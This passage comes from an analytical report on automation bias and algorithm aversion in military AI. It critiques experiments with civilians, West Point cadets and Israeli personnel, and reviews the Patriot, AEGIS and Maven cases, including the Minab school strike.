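The team had measured these attitudes a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. Horowitz and Kahn asked about trust right after the ten rounds, when the advice could have influenced the answers. But only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had taken the earlier survey. The team also did not randomise attitudes, so the link between liking AI and missing its errors is only a correlation.

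Beck and colleagues did randomise effort, requiring half the participants to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says, but they also rejected fewer of its correct figures. Their accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for those who only had to say that a figure was wrong.

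People accepted some errors for reasons that had little to do with trust. Participants caught 82% of misprinted figures, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Someone who doesn't know the rules will miss the mistake however sceptical they are of AI, just as a respondent who can't tell the aircraft apart has no good grounds for overruling the algorithm.

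The two tasks also encourage different amounts of reliance. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents committed to an answer before they saw any advice, while Beck and colleagues' participants saw the AI's figure first and had to find a reason to reject it. The levels of reliance therefore can't be compared across the two studies, but the direction of the trust effect can, and Beck and colleagues' evidence for it is stronger. They didn't measure how much their participants knew about AI, so the evidence that reliance rises and then falls as knowledge increases still comes only from the aircraft task.

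## Evidence from cadets, soldiers and deployed systems

Few of the people in the nine-country sample would ever use a military targeting system. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to 236 West Point cadets, 45% of the 529 they had invited. They offered the cadets a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points for taking part. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the 2022 sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

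Kahn and colleagues tested two rival predictions about automation bias. Cadets might show more of it than civilians, because officers who have to decide fast might leave decisions to software, or less, because their training might teach them to use software critically. In either case, the researchers expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion than civilians.

### How often cadets followed wrong advice

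In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. But these percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. In a regression limited to rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

Even in those rounds, some respondents had already chosen the wrong answer and so had no right answer to give up. This was less common among cadets, who identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for civilians. If both groups did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, and half the advice was wrong, then cadets gave up a right answer about 10% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and civilians about 35%.

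| Rounds counted | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Rounds with wrong advice (regression estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds where wrong advice contradicted a right answer (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |

The gap is probably wider than it appears in the headline figures, although the cadets made only 20 errors. The regression adjusts for multiple rounds from the same person, and its 95% confidence intervals are 4% to 12% for cadets and 15% to 21% for civilians.

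Cadets also switched more often when the questionnaire described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) than when it described the adviser as still in testing (4.6%). They switched almost as often for a human adviser (6.1%) as for an AI (6.5%). The civilians barely reacted to how well tested the adviser was or to whether it was an AI or a human.

Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of justified confidence, meaning trust that matches a system's real accuracy. The label in this task gave participants no information about accuracy, but paying attention to test results is a good habit when those results are reported honestly. It would also make participants easier to mislead if a supplier exaggerated its testing.

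The actual rate of switching is unclear because the paper's text gives overall rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians, while its tables give 14% and 23%. Kahn and colleagues don't explain the difference. In both sets of figures, cadets switched roughly 60% as often as civilians.

### The problem with the aversion figures

Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the civilians'. They infer that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

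The figures don't support this. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to it, and algorithm aversion as rejecting correct advice. They don't say how they classified people whose first answer already matched the correct advice. Those people had no reason to switch, so a strict reading of the definition would count them as averse to algorithms.

The arithmetic suggests that this is what happened. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice:

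236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

This is close to the 516 rounds in the analysis, which seems to include every easier round with AI advice. The advice would have been right in about 258 of them, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 cases of aversion. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89% of the rounds with correct advice, even though the cadets had just identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly.

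Most of the "averse" cadets had therefore probably kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed. Any group that seldom switches would score nearly 50% on this measure, which explains why the two groups look so alike and why aversion appears far more common than automation bias in both. A better measure would count only the rounds in which the AI was right and the respondent's first answer was wrong. The paper doesn't report how many such rounds there were, so we can't tell whether cadets reject good advice more or less often than civilians.

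### Whether training explains the gap

The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is better established than its cause. All cadets go through basic military training, and West Point teaches all of them about AI. Kahn and colleagues think this training makes cadets more likely to use AI appropriately, but concede that they can't prove it.

The groups differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. By 2025, many cadets had presumably seen chatbots make mistakes. Among cadets, those who disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points, while among civilians, those who agreed led by 27 points. People who doubt that AI is more accurate have a reason to switch less, whether or not they have military training.

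The gap remains after the regression controls for practice accuracy, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. But the regression can't separate the effect of West Point from the effect of time, because every civilian answered in 2022 and every cadet in 2025. It also doesn't control for nationality, and its adjustment for skill is incomplete because five practice aircraft give only a rough idea of how good someone is at the task.

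AI background had no significant relationship with errors in this regression, which is awkward for the idea that education about AI made the difference. Kahn and colleagues also say that cadets are further along the earlier background curve towards good calibration, but the cadets' scores don't fit that claim well. Cadets averaged 0.41 on the index, compared with 0.25 for the civilians, and switching on the 2022 curve peaks at about 0.42. The new index weights its parts differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but taken at face value, the curve predicts that cadets would switch more than civilians.

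The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the study's findings, because the experimenters didn't train anyone. Horowitz was more careful in the same article, saying that training "could be effective" and that the training cadets receive is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Researchers could test directly whether training works by teaching a random half of a cadet class about automation bias before giving the whole class the task.

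### Soldiers deciding on strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, found Israeli military personnel reluctant to follow AI. Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa built a replica of a real AI system that recommends targets and used it in two experiments with 2,015 people.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The difference was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes that giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap. The study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), makes the weaker claim that explanations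 reduced the aversion to the AI.

Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. The team compared trust in AI with trust in humans, so the finding doesn't show whether participants trusted either too much. Suppose a group approves 70% of strikes when a human recommends them and 60% of the same strikes when an AI does. The group prefers human advice, but it might still approve most of the AI's mistaken recommendations.

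Approving a strike is also a different kind of decision from identifying an aircraft. Researchers can score an identification because the aircraft is either friendly or hostile. Whether a strike is worth the civilian deaths it will cause is partly a moral judgment, and a soldier who trusts the AI's accuracy may still refuse because they fear prosecution or think a machine should have no part in the choice. The same person could therefore readily accept an algorithm's identification of an aircraft but hesitate to approve a strike it recommends.

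Senior American officers also seem to trust AI less for strikes than for intelligence collection. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in hypothetical systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for systems with the highest precision and 0.59 for those with the lowest precision tested. Because the systems were hypothetical, the ratings can't show whether the officers would catch a real system's errors.

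Professionals may be less prone to automation bias because they take the task seriously. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed studies of people using AI to analyse data. They say nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the studies that found it used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave experts a task unlike their real work. Three gave experts a realistic task and found much weaker automation bias. The four studies that found none also gave experts realistic tasks.

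The breakdown adds up to ten studies, not nine, and either number is too small to isolate the cause. But the pattern suggests another explanation for the West Point result. A cadet who expects to command soldiers has more reason to examine the aircraft carefully than someone filling in an online questionnaire.

### Patriot and AEGIS

Crews doing their own jobs in combat were motivated, but disasters still happened. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. Crews can identify each object themselves, or let the system identify it and then decide whether to fire. In the most automated mode, the system fires unless someone stops it.

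The Army preferred automation because a crew has very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default. Critics said training relied on rote drills, and crews knew that Patriot had performed well in the 1991 Gulf War.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement.

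Confirming the engagement was an error of commission. Whether it was also automation bias depends on what the crew could have checked in the time available, and a more sceptical operator might have had no better information. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, found a series of human and machine failures, including displays and software poorly suited to the mission.

The Navy gave people a larger role in AEGIS, where several qualified sailors help identify a track even in autonomous mode. Yet the USS *Vincennes* was using AEGIS when its crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. The system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

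Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, whose report they cite, write only that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". A crew that misreads a screen under extreme stress hasn't decided to overrule the machine. The distinction matters because a clearer display would help people who misread the information, while people who distrust the system need evidence that it is reliable.

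The comparison shows that neither policy guarantees safety, but a handful of disasters can't show which one is safer. Some of the evidence for the Navy's scepticism also postdates the shootdown. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote a training manual which warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may malfunction, but the manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, and may reflect lessons the Navy drew from it.

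### Maven and the Minab school strike

The Maven Smart System, named after the project that Google employees protested in 2018, combines data from many sources to help commanders find targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in a US Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war.

Shereshevsky argues that such speed is dangerous even if people check every recommendation properly. A traditional process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could find 50 in a day. Armed forces have often attacked less than the law allows, partly because they lacked the capacity, and software removes that limit. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical, but experiments on individual decisions can't detect this risk.

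On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The review reportedly blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and staff cuts as well as overreliance on AI, which is the only cause mentioned in the headline.

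Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026).

As of late October, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its inquiry into the Iran school strike. Investigators started work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the results in July, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

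This reporting is good evidence that the strike relied on outdated information, and weaker evidence that people relied too much on Maven. To establish automation bias, we would need to know what the system displayed, what contrary evidence the operators had and how long they had to consider it. A human analyst with the same outdated images might have chosen the same building. If staff cuts removed the people who would have checked, the main failure was the commanders' or the department's.

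Neither public defence rules out automation bias. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, but a human makes the final decision in every case of automation bias in a decision-support system. Palantir may be right that its software worked as designed, but operators could still have trusted it too much.

### Human oversight and experience

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. The person may defer to the machine or make things worse by interfering. US Navy F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep both hands off the control stick during takeoff from an aircraft carrier because the flight computer handles the launch more reliably. Kahn wants armed forces to rely on testing, doctrine and rigorous training, and thinks they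 are well placed to do so because they have unusual control over the people who use their systems.

The carrier example shows that human control isn't always safer. It offers less guidance on targeting, because engineers can test a catapult launch repeatedly under known conditions, while an enemy tries to make targets hard to identify.

Horowitz is optimistic that experience will reduce automation bias. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he describes three stages in adopting a technology. People trust it too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and eventually about as much as it deserves. He calls the model notional and says education can speed up the process. He also accepts that some excess distrust may be useful in nuclear early warning. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly treated a warning of an American missile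 attack as a malfunction.

One of Horowitz's examples of automation bias is doubtful. He says the pilots of the Air France flight that crashed in 2009 trusted an autopilot that indicated they were not crashing. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the autopilot had switched itself off and the computer was warning of a stall. They think automation contributed, because pilots who rarely fly by hand may lose the skill, but they say the pilots failed to respond to a correct warning.

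Experience can also encourage too much trust. Patriot's success in 1991 helped persuade the crews of 2003 that they could rely on it. And experience with one version of a system doesn't necessarily prepare people for the next. Boeing added software to the 737 Max that could push the aircraft's nose down, and didn't explain the change properly to pilots. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Armed forces that frequently update their AI will face the same problem, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend that they revise their policies and procedures whenever the technology changes.
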